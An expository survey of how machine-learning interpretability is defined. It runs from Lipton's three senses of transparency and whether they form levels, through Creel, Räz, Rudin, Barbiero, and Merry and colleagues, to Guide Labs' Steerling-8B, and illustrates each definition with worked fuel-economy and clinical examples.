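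For realistic networks, the best theory predicts overall quantities instead of individual weights, such as the curvature of the error surface in the direction where it curves most. Suppose the error along one direction is ½sw², where s is the curvature and w is the distance from the minimum. A step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηs)w. If s exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots and ends further from the minimum than it began. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, and at a curvature of 25 the distance grows by half at every step. In experiments that use all the training data at every step, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Researchers can explain why it stops there, but they still lack a quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks.

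Similarly, the error on new data falls along a smooth curve as the network, the dataset and the amount of computation grow, but no theory can reliably predict how steep the curve will be. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about the field, still write that people train networks with methods found "largely through trial and error".

Lipton also wanted a guarantee that training would work on new problems. The new convergence theorems concern the training error, which can be low even when there is nothing to learn. *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* illustrates its result with a network trained on random data. The classical proofs for linear models have the same limit, because least squares also finds the best weights for random labels, even though its predictions for new cases are worthless.

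### Whether this is a property of the model

A model can predict a car's fuel economy from five features of the car by first turning them into a million new features. For each new feature, a program draws five random weights and a random constant, computes the weighted sum of the car's features plus the constant, and takes the cosine. The prediction is a weighted sum of the million cosines, and ridge regression sets their weights.

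This training meets all of Lipton's criteria. The error surface is strictly convex, the solution is unique for every dataset, and the formula for ridge weights gives it directly. A different random draw would give different features, but once the features are fixed, training is deterministic.

The model itself is not readable. Each cosine mixes vehicle weight, horsepower and the other features in random proportions, so neither the cosines nor their weights have a meaning that a person could state. Calculating one prediction by hand would take 13 steps per cosine, or 13 million in total. At ten seconds per step and eight hours every day, that is more than 12 years of work. The model is a neural network with one hidden layer, in which training adjusts only the output weights.

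Another, more general reason to doubt that algorithmic transparency describes models is that different procedures can produce the same model. Suppose one analyst finds the formula 34 − 4.6 × weight by least squares and another guesses it. They have the same model, which makes the same predictions for every car. Only the first analyst used a procedure with a guarantee, so the guarantee must belong to the procedure. *Scope of Interpretability* takes this view, noting that algorithm transparency requires no knowledge of the data or the learned model. Molnar then sets the subject aside because his book is about interpreting models.

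Knowing the procedure can still help someone interpret a model. Someone who knows that least squares produced the car formula knows that no other straight line has a lower squared error on those cars, and that its errors on them average zero. Someone who knows that a formula came from the lasso knows that a feature missing from it may still be relevant. In both cases, the knowledge is useful only if the person can read the formula. Someone who learns only that the million cosine weights are optimal still does not know why the model predicts 15 miles per gallon for a particular car.

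Lipton's reason for wanting this property also concerns the training procedure. If a program retrains a model every night, nobody can inspect tomorrow's model in advance. A proof about the training is one of the few assurances available beforehand, whether or not anyone will be able to understand the resulting model.

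## Whether one kind of transparency implies another

Algorithmic transparency does not imply simulatability or decomposability. The training of the model with a million random cosines is well understood, but nobody can read the model itself. Some authors hold that the implication runs in the other direction. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, arrange the three senses as levels, with algorithmic transparency at the bottom, decomposability above it and simulatability at the top. Each level includes those below it. On this view, showing that a model is simulatable also shows that it is decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

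*Recent Advances in Malware Detection* repeats this idea as the view of "the literature", and *Greybox XAI* (2022) ranks the senses as three degrees, from least to most transparent. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* numbers the levels in the opposite order, with simulatability first. Lipton used the word "level" when he introduced the senses, but he did not claim that one level includes another.

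### The argument for levels

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues build the inclusion into their definitions. They call a model algorithmically transparent if people can explore it fully by mathematical analysis. It is also decomposable if a person can understand every part without additional tools, and simulatable if it is, on top of that, self-contained enough to think about as a whole. As an argument, this comes to roughly the following:

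1. A person can think about a simulatable model as a whole.
2. Nobody can think about a model as a whole without understanding its inputs, parameters and calculations.
3. Therefore every simulatable model is decomposable.
4. Anyone who understands a model's inputs, parameters and calculations understands how it gets from input to output.
5. Understanding how a model gets from input to output is algorithmic transparency.
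6. Therefore every decomposable model is algorithmically transparent, and so is every simulatable one.

Premise 1 holds if simulating a model includes contemplating all of it. If stepping through one prediction counts as simulating the model, the premise fails for deep trees, because a person can easily follow one path but cannot think about the whole tree.

Premise 2 depends on what it takes to understand an input. A person can know exactly how the formula 2 + 0.5x₁ − 1.2x₂ + 3x₃ behaves without knowing what any x measures. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring readable inputs for simulatability too. They write that a simulatable tree has few features and that the meaning of those features is easy to understand. This makes the premise true of inputs by definition, but it also makes the label "not simulatable" less informative, because the label no longer shows whether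 a model is too long or its features are hard to understand.

The premise can still fail when the inputs are readable. Suppose the network with five inputs and three hidden units predicts fuel economy from five named features of a car. A person can work through its 39 steps in six and a half minutes and, with some patience, examine the eight linear formulas it switches between. But each hidden unit mixes weight, horsepower and the other features in some proportion, and the result need not correspond to any property of a car.

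Premise 4 is the safest. Premise 5 is true if algorithmic transparency concerns the path from input to output, but not if it concerns training, as Lipton meant. A person can understand every part of a formula without knowing how somebody found it. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) follows Lipton, defining algorithmically transparent models as those whose training people can investigate mathematically. It also calls the three senses "levels", although nothing supports inferring algorithmic transparency from decomposability under this definition.

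### The eight combinations

The table uses Lipton's definitions. A model counts as simulatable here only if a person can both take in the whole model and work out a prediction within an hour, assuming each step takes ten seconds.

| Simulatable | Parts have meaning | Training understood | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | The car formula, 34 − 4.6 × weight, from least squares |
| yes | yes | no | Six rules about named features, from an undocumented search |
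| yes | no | yes | Three least-squares weights on anonymous inputs |
| yes | no | no | The 39-step neural network |
| no | yes | yes | An additive model with 500 named features |
| no | yes | no | A tree of 5,000 readable questions, from an undocumented search |
| no | no | yes | A million random cosines with ridge weights |
| no | no | no | A large neural network that recognises images |

All eight combinations have examples, so no sense implies another, and even two senses together do not guarantee the third. If the senses were levels, only four combinations could occur: all three senses, all but simulatability, algorithmic transparency alone, and none. The six rules, the three anonymous weights, the small network and the large tree are examples of the other four.

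The model with anonymous inputs could be the formula above. For the inputs 4, 5 and 1, it predicts 2 + 2 − 6 + 3 = 1, a calculation that takes six steps, or one minute. A person can also answer counterfactual questions about it, since raising x₃ by one always adds 3 to the prediction. Least squares guarantees that no other weights fit the training data as well, provided that no input is a linear combination of the others and the constant. But nobody outside the organisation that removed the names can tell whether x₃ is a count of missed payments or a body temperature. Publishing the names would make the model decomposable without changing any of its numbers.

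A rule list can be simulatable and decomposable without being algorithmically transparent. Suppose a lender buys a program that produces six rules, such as "if the applicant missed two payments last year, refuse". An applicant can check the rules in a minute and knows what each one means. But suppose nobody at the lender knows what score the program was designed to maximise, whether it compared all possible lists or stopped after an hour, or whether it would return the same list if run again. An applicant who objects to the fourth rule then cannot find out from the lender whether the program evaluated an equally accurate list without it.

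The additive model sums 500 curves, one for each named feature. If the modeller builds the curves from fixed simple pieces and sets their weights by ridge regression, training has exactly one solution. A doctor can read any curve by itself, but reading all of them at a minute each would take more than eight hours. Computing one prediction by hand means reading one value from each curve and adding the values, which would take about two hours and 47 minutes at 20 seconds per curve.

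### Disputed cells

Several of these models would be classified differently under slightly different definitions. If the time limit were a working day instead of an hour, a person could finish calculating a prediction from the 500-feature model. The model would then be simulatable if simulatability requires only the calculation, but not if a person must also contemplate all 500 curves together.

Which row the rule list belongs in depends on who has to understand the search. The person who programmed the search may understand it perfectly, and publishing a manual for it would move the list to the top row without changing any of its rules.

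Researchers disagree about whether a decision tree stays decomposable as it grows. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues write that a growing tree first stops being simulatable and then, with more growth and complex relations between features, stops being decomposable. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) uses trees with a linear formula at the end of each path, and holds that they stay decomposable "even if they grow big". The second view is closer to Lipton's definition, because adding questions to a tree does not take away the meaning of the questions already there, although complex relations between features can.

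It is also hard to say whether the training of an ordinary greedy decision tree is algorithmically transparent, since nobody can prove that it finds the best tree. *Greybox XAI* lists decision trees among six types of model that are "always algorithmically transparent", which is true only if knowing the training procedure is enough to make a model algorithmically transparent.

The sharpest disagreement concerns support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues classify them as failing all three senses, while *Explainable AI* (2021), another survey, lists them among the models that satisfy all three. Neither classification is right for every support vector machine. The simplest version is a weighted sum with a threshold, so with three named features it is as easy to read as a logistic regression. Other versions use a similarity formula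 to compare each new case with many stored ones, and nobody could work through thousands of comparisons. Training is convex for the standard versions, so on Lipton's reading even the large ones are algorithmically transparent.

Nearest-neighbour methods are another hard case because their rule is simple, but the stored cases are part of the model. With five features, measuring the distance to one stored case takes five subtractions, five squarings and four additions. With 10,000 stored cases, the distances for a single prediction take 140,000 steps, which would take a person more than 48 eight-hour days at ten seconds a step. Billa and colleagues reply that a person could understand the model's behaviour "in principle" by examining the stored cases, but any model can be understood in principle if time does not matter.

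Billa and colleagues label linear models decomposable and decision trees simulatable, yet write that linear models offer the highest degree of transparency. They therefore do not treat the kinds of transparency as successive levels with simulatability at the top, which would place trees above linear models.

### Algorithm, code and run

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides the subject differently. Creel is a philosopher of science, and her main examples are programs that scientists depend on, such as climate simulations. She separates three kinds of knowledge about a program:

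- **Functional transparency** is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the general rules by which it turns inputs into outputs.
- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- **Run transparency** is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

This division covers errors that Lipton's three senses miss, because a model can be clear on paper while the computer does something else. The car formula is transparent in all three of Lipton's senses, but nobody could find either of the following mistakes by studying it. Suppose a programmer's code drops the decimals from the car's weight in thousands of pounds. A car of 3,600 pounds then counts as 3 instead of 3.6, and the program returns 20.2 miles per gallon instead of 17.4. Or suppose the code is correct but someone enters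 weights in kilograms. For a 4,000-pound car, the program then returns 25.7 miles per gallon instead of 15.6, which is plausible enough to escape notice.

Creel's own cases are of this kind. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation with two standard cosmology packages and found coding errors unknown to other cosmologists. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, which corrupts the data even if the algorithm and code are faultless. Programmers of climate models add local fixes that have no theoretical motivation, and these can change which algorithm the whole program carries out.

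Creel also criticises Lipton's definition of simulatability. Following the steps from one input to one output shows little about a program whose other paths are much more complicated, for example when the path followed immediately returns an error message. Lipton's wording leaves open whether a person must be able to follow one path or all of them. Creel argues that even following all of them would not be enough, and that a person needs a map of how the parts work together.

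Her division also has a gap. She counts Lipton's algorithmic transparency as one kind of functional transparency and regards structural transparency as combining the best features of simulatability and decomposability, but a model can have one of those two properties without the other. The model with three anonymous weights is short, but its inputs have no meaning, while the model with 500 named curves has meaningful parts but is too long. Someone who wants to improve either model needs to know which property it lacks, because the first needs a list of names and the second needs fewer features.

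Creel holds that her three forms are also independent. A person can trace a small neural network neuron by neuron, and so know how the code produces a classification, without knowing why the network classified the image correctly. Conversely, a person can know that a program performs linear regression without knowing how its code is written, since many programs do the same thing. *Contextual Trust* (2023) agrees with the second point but notes that in some settings the source code plausibly yields an acceptable description of the algorithm. It surely does for a ten-line program that computes the car formula. Creel can accept this, because she denies only that one form implies another.

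Unlike Lipton, Creel counts some post-hoc explanations as transparency. Google researchers generated images to show which features a network used to recognise dumbbells, and the images included arms. The researchers suspected that every dumbbell in the training images had an arm holding it. Creel considers this run transparency because it revealed a feature of the training data that neither the code nor the algorithm would have revealed.

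### Two ways for a model to be simple

Even one narrow sense of understanding may differ from model to model. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability: Simple isn't easy*, considers only whether a person understands the function that a trained model computes. He places this under Creel's functional transparency and sets aside how the model arose in training and whether it is true to the world. He therefore leaves out fragile weights, one of Lipton's main complaints about linear models.

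Linear models and small trees both do well by this standard, but Räz argues that people understand them in different ways. A linear model is simple because of the form of its formula, so anyone who knows how it responds to a change at one point knows how it responds everywhere. A tree is simple because it divides the possible inputs into regions and makes one prediction for each. A reader can't infer one region's prediction from another's, so they have to start with the whole division and then look at the prediction in each region.

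He looks for a mathematical property that could explain why linear models and small decision trees are both easy to understand, and finds none. Linear functions are smooth, and they never rise in one place and fall in another as a single feature increases. The output of a small tree can jump up and then down again. The two families share only the constant functions, such as a tree with no questions or a linear model whose weights are all zero.

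Two more flexible kinds of model show the same division. A GAM is additive, like a linear model. Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) use simpler pieces than a GAM's curves but can multiply them together. One piece might be zero up to x = 5 and then rise by one for each unit of x, so it equals 2 at x = 7. The product of two pieces is an interaction that applies only in part of the input space, much like a branch of a tree. The program that selects the final MARS model penalises both the number of terms, as in a sparse linear model, and the number of breakpoints, as in a small tree. Räz points out that no theory determines how to balance the two.

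From these cases he extracts four things that make a model harder to understand: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves and more complicated interactions. Reducing one can increase another. A modeller who chooses a GAM over MARS, for example, accepts more complicated curves to avoid interactions, and there is no common scale for judging whether that makes the model easier to understand. A model can also remain interpretable when more than two features interact, even though nobody can plot the result. A tree only three questions deep can involve three interacting features on one path, and people read such trees easily.

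Räz is a little too generous to linear models when he compares them with trees. He writes that linear models, unlike trees, need no size limit because they do not overfit, meaning adapt to chance details of the training data. But a linear model with 500 features and 400 training cases can usually fit every label exactly, so it needs a limit too. He also takes Lipton's simulatability to mean that a model's output is efficient to compute, a criterion that most large neural networks also meet.

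Räz's main conclusion does not depend on these points. He agrees with Lipton that interpretability is not one thing, but denies that this makes it ill-defined. He compares it to mathematical proof. Different theorems need different methods, yet people can check clearly whether a given proof works. Similarly, one can say exactly what a reader understands about a particular GAM or tree. The comparison is limited because a proof either works or does not, while Räz thinks understanding comes in degrees. In a later chapter, *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024), he proposes naming both the part of machine learning that someone wants to explain and the part they use to explain it. For instance, in a proof about ridge regression, the training procedure explains the weights, while a reader of the car formula uses a weight to explain a prediction.

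Räz doubts that one could get a yes-or-no definition by setting a threshold and calling every model above it interpretable, because one would first have to combine the four dimensions into a single degree.

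## Definitions that put one test in place of three

Several groups of researchers have proposed a single definition of "inherently interpretable" to replace the three. Their definitions apply to one model at a time, unlike Barceló and colleagues' ranking by computational complexity, which compares whole families of models. None of the definitions requires anyone to understand how the model is trained, so all of them drop algorithmic transparency. They differ in how much of simulatability and decomposability they keep, and in what a person has to decide before applying them.

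### Constraints chosen for the domain

The oldest of these definitions goes back to Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, restate it as their first principle. An interpretable model obeys a set of constraints that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand, and the right constraints depend on the domain. In a typical case, a program searches for the model f with the lowest value of

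average error of f + C × interpretability penalty of f

among all models that meet any strict limits the modeller has set. The lasso fits this pattern, with λ as C. A strict limit could be a maximum depth for a decision tree, or a rule that predicted risk must never fall as blood pressure rises.

Rudin and colleagues compare choosing interpretability constraints to choosing an accuracy measure. Nobody expects one measure of accuracy to suit every task, and they think trying to list every measure of interpretability would be equally futile. Sparsity is a good constraint for a table of medical records but a poor one for photographs, since a classifier that used only a few pixels would not be easier to understand. For photographs, they recommend networks that compare an image with known examples. A seven-rule list and such a network can therefore both count as interpretable without sharing any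 particular property.

The constraint can be based on either of Lipton's first two senses. For example, a model might be limited to five weights for simulatability, or required to be a sum of curves for decomposability. For most problems with tabular data, Rudin and colleagues prefer what they call a fully interpretable model, whose full calculations a person can understand, which is close to simulatability.

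The main weakness of Rudin and colleagues' definition is that it describes the kind of model to look for but sets no limit on size, so a model can obey a sensible constraint and still be far too large. The lasso penalty still left 55,038 genetic variants in Richland and colleagues' model for height, so one prediction takes 110,076 steps, or about 306 hours at ten seconds per step. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that a model found this way may not be interpretable enough to use.

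### Two routes to the same answer

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, wanted a definition precise enough to derive design rules from. They call a function interpretable to a user if the function and the user, each by their own inference, reach the same result from the same input. The formal version has three ingredients. The model is a function m, the user's own way of inferring an answer is a function h, and τ (the Greek letter tau) translates the model's inputs and outputs into terms the user knows. The model is interpretable to that user, under that translation, if and only if

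τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

Barbiero and colleagues draw this as a square with two routes from the input to the answer:

- Run the model, then translate its output into human terms.
- Translate the input into human terms, then infer the answer without the model.

Mathematicians say the diagram commutes if both routes always end in the same place. In the paper's example, a model takes two numbers about a coloured digit and returns a third. The user translates x₁ as "is a one", x₂ as "is red" and the output as "is even".

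| Input (x₁, x₂) | Model's output | Input in human terms | Person's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | not a one, red | even |
| (0, 0) | 1 | not a one, not red | even |
| (1, 0) | 0 | a one, not red | not even |

The only digits here are 0 and 1, so a digit that is not a 1 must be even. The translated outputs match the person's conclusions in all three rows. To finish the check, someone would also have to try a red 1.

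This definition requires a person to reach the model's answer, as simulatability does, but not to follow its steps. A network with a billion weights that labels every handwritten digit as people do would be interpretable to anyone who can read numbers, because both routes lead to the same digit for every image, even though nobody could follow its calculations. Barbiero and colleagues also call a model partially interpretable if the routes agree for only some inputs, so an ordinary digit classifier that makes a few mistakes would still score well. Hase and Bansal balanced their test cases to avoid mistaking knowledge of the subject for knowledge of the model.

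Whether a model counts as interpretable also depends on which of a person's ways of thinking h represents. The pneumonia model, for example, lowers the predicted risk for patients with asthma. A doctor who relies on medical knowledge would expect asthma to raise the risk, so the two routes disagree. If the same doctor instead reads the same model's curves and adds up the terms, the routes agree.

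Barbiero and colleagues conclude that any function is interpretable in principle, because a suitable h and τ always exist. The simplest choice is to leave the inputs and outputs as they are and let h be the model's own calculation, carried out by someone with enough patience. The model with a million random cosines is then interpretable to a person who can spend 12 years on the calculation. They accept this and add that some users will find a given function much harder to understand than others do. Under this definition, though, calling a model interpretable without naming the user doesn't rule out any model.

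### Why checking takes so many cases

Agreement on the training data doesn't guarantee agreement on new inputs, so a direct check has to cover every possible input. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 cases, and each further feature doubles the number. A picture of 10 × 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The paper mistakenly says that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is closer to 10⁸⁰, but it is still far too many to check. A computer that checked a billion pictures per second would need about 40 trillion years.

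Knowing the form of the model can remove the problem. If both the model and the user's rule are weighted sums of 100 yes-or-no features, 101 cases are enough to check that they agree everywhere. The case in which every feature is 0 gives the constant, and each case with a single 1 then gives one weight. This is a good reason to care about how a model works as well as about its answers, but the definition mentions only the answers.

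Barbiero and colleagues instead assume that a small set of variables, called concepts, carries all the information in the input that matters for the task. If ten yes-or-no concepts can replace the 100 pixels, the user has only 1,024 combinations to check. The translation must also be sound, meaning that it preserves which objects a word applies to. For example, "red" can be soundly translated into Latin as "rubrum" but not as "unum", which means "one". They prove that a check can take fewer steps than going through the full table exactly when conditions of this kind hold.

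The shortcut covers only the step from the concepts to the output. Another component, usually a neural network, still has to work out from the pixels whether the object is red. A user who has checked all 1,024 combinations knows what the model does with "red", but not whether it will recognise a red object in the next picture.

### Putting the user's limits into the definition

Four of these researchers and four new colleagues later proposed a broader theory that takes the user's limits into account. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, start from a description of the person or group who has to understand the model. They work out the case of a user who has a fixed vocabulary, attaches a meaning to each word and can handle only a limited amount of computation. For this user, a model has to meet three premises:

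- **Concept alignment:** the model uses each word as the user does. If the user thinks that one apple is larger than another, the model's value for "size" must be higher for that apple too.
- **Dependence on concepts:** the shared concepts fix the output. If the model recognises apples by size and roundness, changing the background of the picture must not change its answer.
- **A manageable form:** the model combines the concepts only in ways that the user can reason about. Nobody can make sense of a rule with a thousand conditions, even if every condition is clear.

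The theory turns each premise into a symmetry, a statement that some change leaves something else the same. Suppose the user can reason only about straight lines. On a straight line, the value at any point equals the average of the values at equal distances on either side. For 2c + 1, the value at c = 3 is 7, which is the average of 5 and 9, the values at 2 and 4. For c², the value at 3 is 9 but the average of the values at 2 and 4 is 10, so c² fails the condition. A modeller can penalise violations of such a condition during training or choose an architecture that always satisfies it.

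Researchers can also test the first premise directly. Barbiero and colleagues coloured a handwritten digit in increasingly strong shades of red and asked three vision-language models which of two versions was redder. The models often got the order wrong and disagreed with one another. Two of them could change their answer when the researchers swapped the positions of the images. Such a model's concept labelled "red" does not match what its users mean by the word.

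The paper places simulatability and decomposability under the third premise. That seems only partly right, since decomposability also requires meaningful inputs, a requirement that belongs under the first. The third premise covers a model's size only if someone sets a limit. A weighted sum of 10,000 concepts passes the straight-line test, just as a sum of two does. The theory has a separate condition for ignoring a given concept, and the person applying it has to decide how many concepts a user can handle.

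In a table that compares dozens of methods, *The Standard Interpretable Model* credits logistic regression and decision trees with none of the three symmetries, because these models take their inputs as given and do nothing to ensure that the inputs match human concepts, a match on which the other two symmetries depend. This objection is fair for a tree that splits on individual pixels, but it makes little sense for the car formula, whose output depends only on the car's weight and changes with it in a straight line. By the paper's own definitions, that formula meets all three premises for anyone who understands weight in pounds. Lipton criticised the habit of rating families of models instead of individual models, and the table does the same, though with the opposite result.

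The theory is also less of a single test than its name suggests. Barbiero and colleagues say that different kinds of users need different premises, just as changing Euclid's postulates gives a different geometry. They do not settle whether their three premises are complete.

### An explanation for every part and every combination

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, wanted a test that a regulator could audit. They use "inherent explainability" for the property that other authors call interpretability. In their view, an explanation always has an audience and a purpose. It must describe the model accurately, in language the audience understands, and serve that purpose.

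They represent a model as a diagram whose points are inputs and operations and whose links carry numbers from one point to the next. An annotation consists of a part of this diagram, a hypothesis about what the part does, and evidence that the audience accepts. For example, the hypothesis might be that one part produces a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50. The evidence could be that the part computes b(age − 50)² + a constant, with b positive. If the algebra is too hard, the evidence can come from an experiment instead, such as removing the part and observing how the predictions change.

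A model passes the test if somebody can give annotations that meet four conditions:

1. Each annotation of a basic part is valid.
2. These annotations together cover every point in the diagram.
3. Every combination of parts has a valid annotation of its own.
4. The top annotation covers the whole model, from the inputs to the output.

The third condition is the main new idea. Suppose one part of a model turns age into a score of 3 and another turns blood pressure into a score of 2. A person who understands each part separately still doesn't know whether the model adds the scores to get 5 or multiplies them to get 6.

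This test keeps decomposability and adds something like Lipton's requirement that a person be able to contemplate the entire model. It does not require the model to be right about the world. Merry and colleagues point out that a fully explained model can be entirely wrong, so a weight on a suppressor variable does not make a model fail the test.

They describe the test as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that passes is explainable, but one that fails may be explainable in some other way. This contradicts their formal definition, where they use "iff" ("if and only if"). The weaker reading is safer because they state it explicitly when they present the test.

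### The regression with 10,000 features

Merry and colleagues apply their test to a linear regression with 10,000 features. Each part is easy to explain, because a feature gets an annotation such as "x₁ contributes 0.3 per unit" and its weight in the formula proves it. After 10,000 such annotations, every point in the diagram has an explanation.

The combination is also easy to state in one sentence: all 10,000 features add up. But that sentence is equally true of every other linear model with the same features, whatever its weights, and it does not show which features matter or why one patient's risk is higher than another's. Merry and colleagues call such an annotation "formally valid but explanatorily vacuous". The regression meets the letter of the four conditions and fails only because most audiences could do nothing with the explanation.

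A modeller could instead explain the model in stages by grouping the features into categories such as laboratory values, medications and habits. With ten items in each group, 10,000 features form 1,000 groups, which form 100 larger groups, then ten, then one. The full explanation would have 10,000 statements about single features and 1,111 about groups. Reading them all at one minute each would take about 185 hours, though a reader could stop at the ten largest groups and still learn something. This depends on the groups being meaningful. If a program generated the features automatically, "group 37" may be no easier to understand than the features inside it.

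The example explains better than a count of features why a long formula can be hard to understand even if each weight is clear. But the difference between five features and 10,000 still depends on how much a person can take in. Merry and colleagues accept "these five factors add up" as an explanation of a small regression, even though it has the same form as the sentence they call vacuous.

They are more lenient with decision trees. Each path gets an annotation ("if these conditions hold, predict this"), and the statement about how the paths combine is that exactly one matches any input. They call this simple and comprehensible. In a full tree of depth 20, that statement would cover more than a million paths, and the reader would learn as little from it as from "all 10,000 features add up". They allow that stating a hypothesis for a path may be difficult in some trees, but by their reasoning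 about the regression, a very large tree should fail at the combination as well.

### The dense network

For neural networks, the difficulty is finding the parts. The example in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* has four inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output. It is dense, meaning every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, so it has 4 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 = 336 links. Any selection of links could be a part, which gives 2³³⁶ candidates (about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹). Most of them compute nothing a person could describe, and the network has no natural boundaries that show where to look. In a sparse network, a neuron with only three links already marks out a small part to examine.

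The conclusion may be right, but the number of selections does not establish it. A linear regression with 336 features also has 336 links, and so 2³³⁶ selections, but nobody needs to search them because each link is an obvious part. The dense network's 33 neurons are obvious candidates too. The question is whether anyone can say what each neuron does, and counting selections of links does not answer it. Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for a network to be explainable, so a failed search would not show that this one is unexplainable.

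This network does not need especially many steps to make a prediction. If its hidden neurons replace negative sums with zero, a prediction takes 336 multiplications, 336 additions and 32 comparisons. At ten seconds per step, a person would finish in just under two hours. A linear model with 352 weights would take the same time, and each of its weights would count as an explained part.

The four conditions also do not specify how much a hypothesis must reveal. Someone could treat the whole network as one part and write "this network estimates fuel economy to within two miles per gallon", with test results as evidence. The statement is clear, verifiable and covers every neuron. Merry and colleagues say that annotations should begin with "primitive" parts, which presumably excludes this, but they also say that their framework does not address how to judge an explanation's quality. This omission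 is the framework's main weakness, because explanation quality is what separates the small regression from the large one.

### A clinical model with a full set of explanations

Merry and colleagues wrote a complete explanation for PREDICT, a model that estimates a person's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. About a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use it. Its developers fitted it to the records of 401,752 patients, of whom 15,386 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. It has 12 predictors, including age, smoking and blood pressure, plus three interaction terms, and uses separate equations for women and men.

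The explanation has 12 annotations for the predictors, four for groups of predictors and one for the whole model. According to the annotation for age, for example, each additional year raises the risk by about 7 to 8%, so ten years roughly double it. The four groups are demographics, biological measurements, behaviour and other illnesses, and the effects of treatment. The annotation for the whole model describes how the groups' contributions add up on a logarithmic scale and how the model then converts the total into a percentage risk.

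A generative AI tool wrote the first draft, and the researchers checked it by hand against the original publications. This is reasonable, because the test is whether the statements are true, not who wrote them. The evidence that people understand the result is weaker. The paper is intended for academics with experience of predictive models, and it treats readers' acceptance of the explanation as evidence that the method works. Nobody asked doctors or patients to predict the model's output or say how it would change if a patient stopped smoking. In the experiments on simulatability, people often answered such questions incorrectly, even for much smaller models.

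### Five conditions for a language model

The most ambitious use of the phrase "inherently interpretable" comes from the company Guide Labs, which applied it to a language model with eight billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the model, Steerling-8B, and a definition to go with it. The definition concerns attributions, which are statements about how much something contributed to an output. The something can be a word in the input or a concept inside the model, such as "sports" or "formal tone". The training must produce a model that meets five conditions:

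1. **Nativeness:** the things that receive credit are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. **Agreement:** the attribution predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change if someone alters one of these things.
3. **Validity:** the alteration is of a kind that the training prepared the model for.
4. **Interpretation:** the human description of each thing is accurate.
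5. **Coverage:** together, these things account for at least a stated share of the output, and the remainder is reported openly.

Steerling-8B meets the condition of nativeness by adding up the contributions of concepts just before it chooses a word. A language model scores every possible next word and is more likely to choose words with higher scores. In Steerling-8B, each score is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. If "sports" adds 2.0 to the score of the word "goal", two other concepts add 0.5 and −0.3, and the remainder is 0.2, the score is 2.4. Removing "sports" from this sum lowers the score by exactly 2.0, the amount attributed to it.

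Validity is easiest to see with words in the input. A program can test how much a word matters by replacing it with a blank. An ordinary language model isn't trained on text with blanks, so the change in its output may be meaningless. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in blanks, so inputs with missing words resemble its training data.

The definition requires decomposability for only one stage of the model and does not require simulatability. Madsen and colleagues write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". The sum of concepts resembles a linear model, but the concept values come from a large neural network that the five conditions leave unexplained. A user can learn that "sports" raised the score of "goal" without learning why the network detected "sports" in the text. Even in the explained stage, each word draws on up to 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts.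 At ten seconds per concept, reading all 160 contributions to one word would take about 27 minutes.

A description can also be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The attribution would correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, so the conditions about the computation would hold, but the label would mislead an auditor looking for gender bias.

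### What Guide Labs measured

The library behind Steerling-8B has 33,732 labelled concepts. A program extracted them from text, and a language model named them. To test whether people recognise the concepts, the researchers gave nine annotators lists of words typical of a concept, without its name. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, a borderline one in 27% and none in 17%. In a second round, which covered only 34 concepts, people rated how well various names fitted the word lists on a scale from 1 to 5. The library's names averaged 3.98, names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or less. Both rounds tested the library rather than the model, because the word lists came from labelled texts rather than from what Steerling-8B does with each concept.

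The table gives the measurements on the model itself after general training, after a shorter second stage with more mathematics and code, and after training to follow instructions.

| Measure | General training | Second stage | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the word scores that comes from concepts | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between a concept's label and the words it favours (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
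| Overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |

In the top row, the concepts that account for almost 90% of each prediction include both labelled human concepts and about 101,000 unlabelled ones, which the model found itself and nobody has described. If labelled concepts contributed 1 point to a score, unlabelled ones 6 and the remainder 1, the share would be 7/8, or 0.875, although only an eighth came from labelled concepts. The published figure does not separate the two kinds. A language model, not a person, gave the ratings in the middle row.

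The remainder also makes the sum exact even if the concepts are nonsense, because the program calculates it by subtracting the concepts' contributions from the network's internal state. Madsen and colleagues recognise that a large remainder would make the decomposition exact but practically uninformative, much like the statement that 10,000 features add up. They therefore penalise the remainder in training and include coverage among the five conditions.

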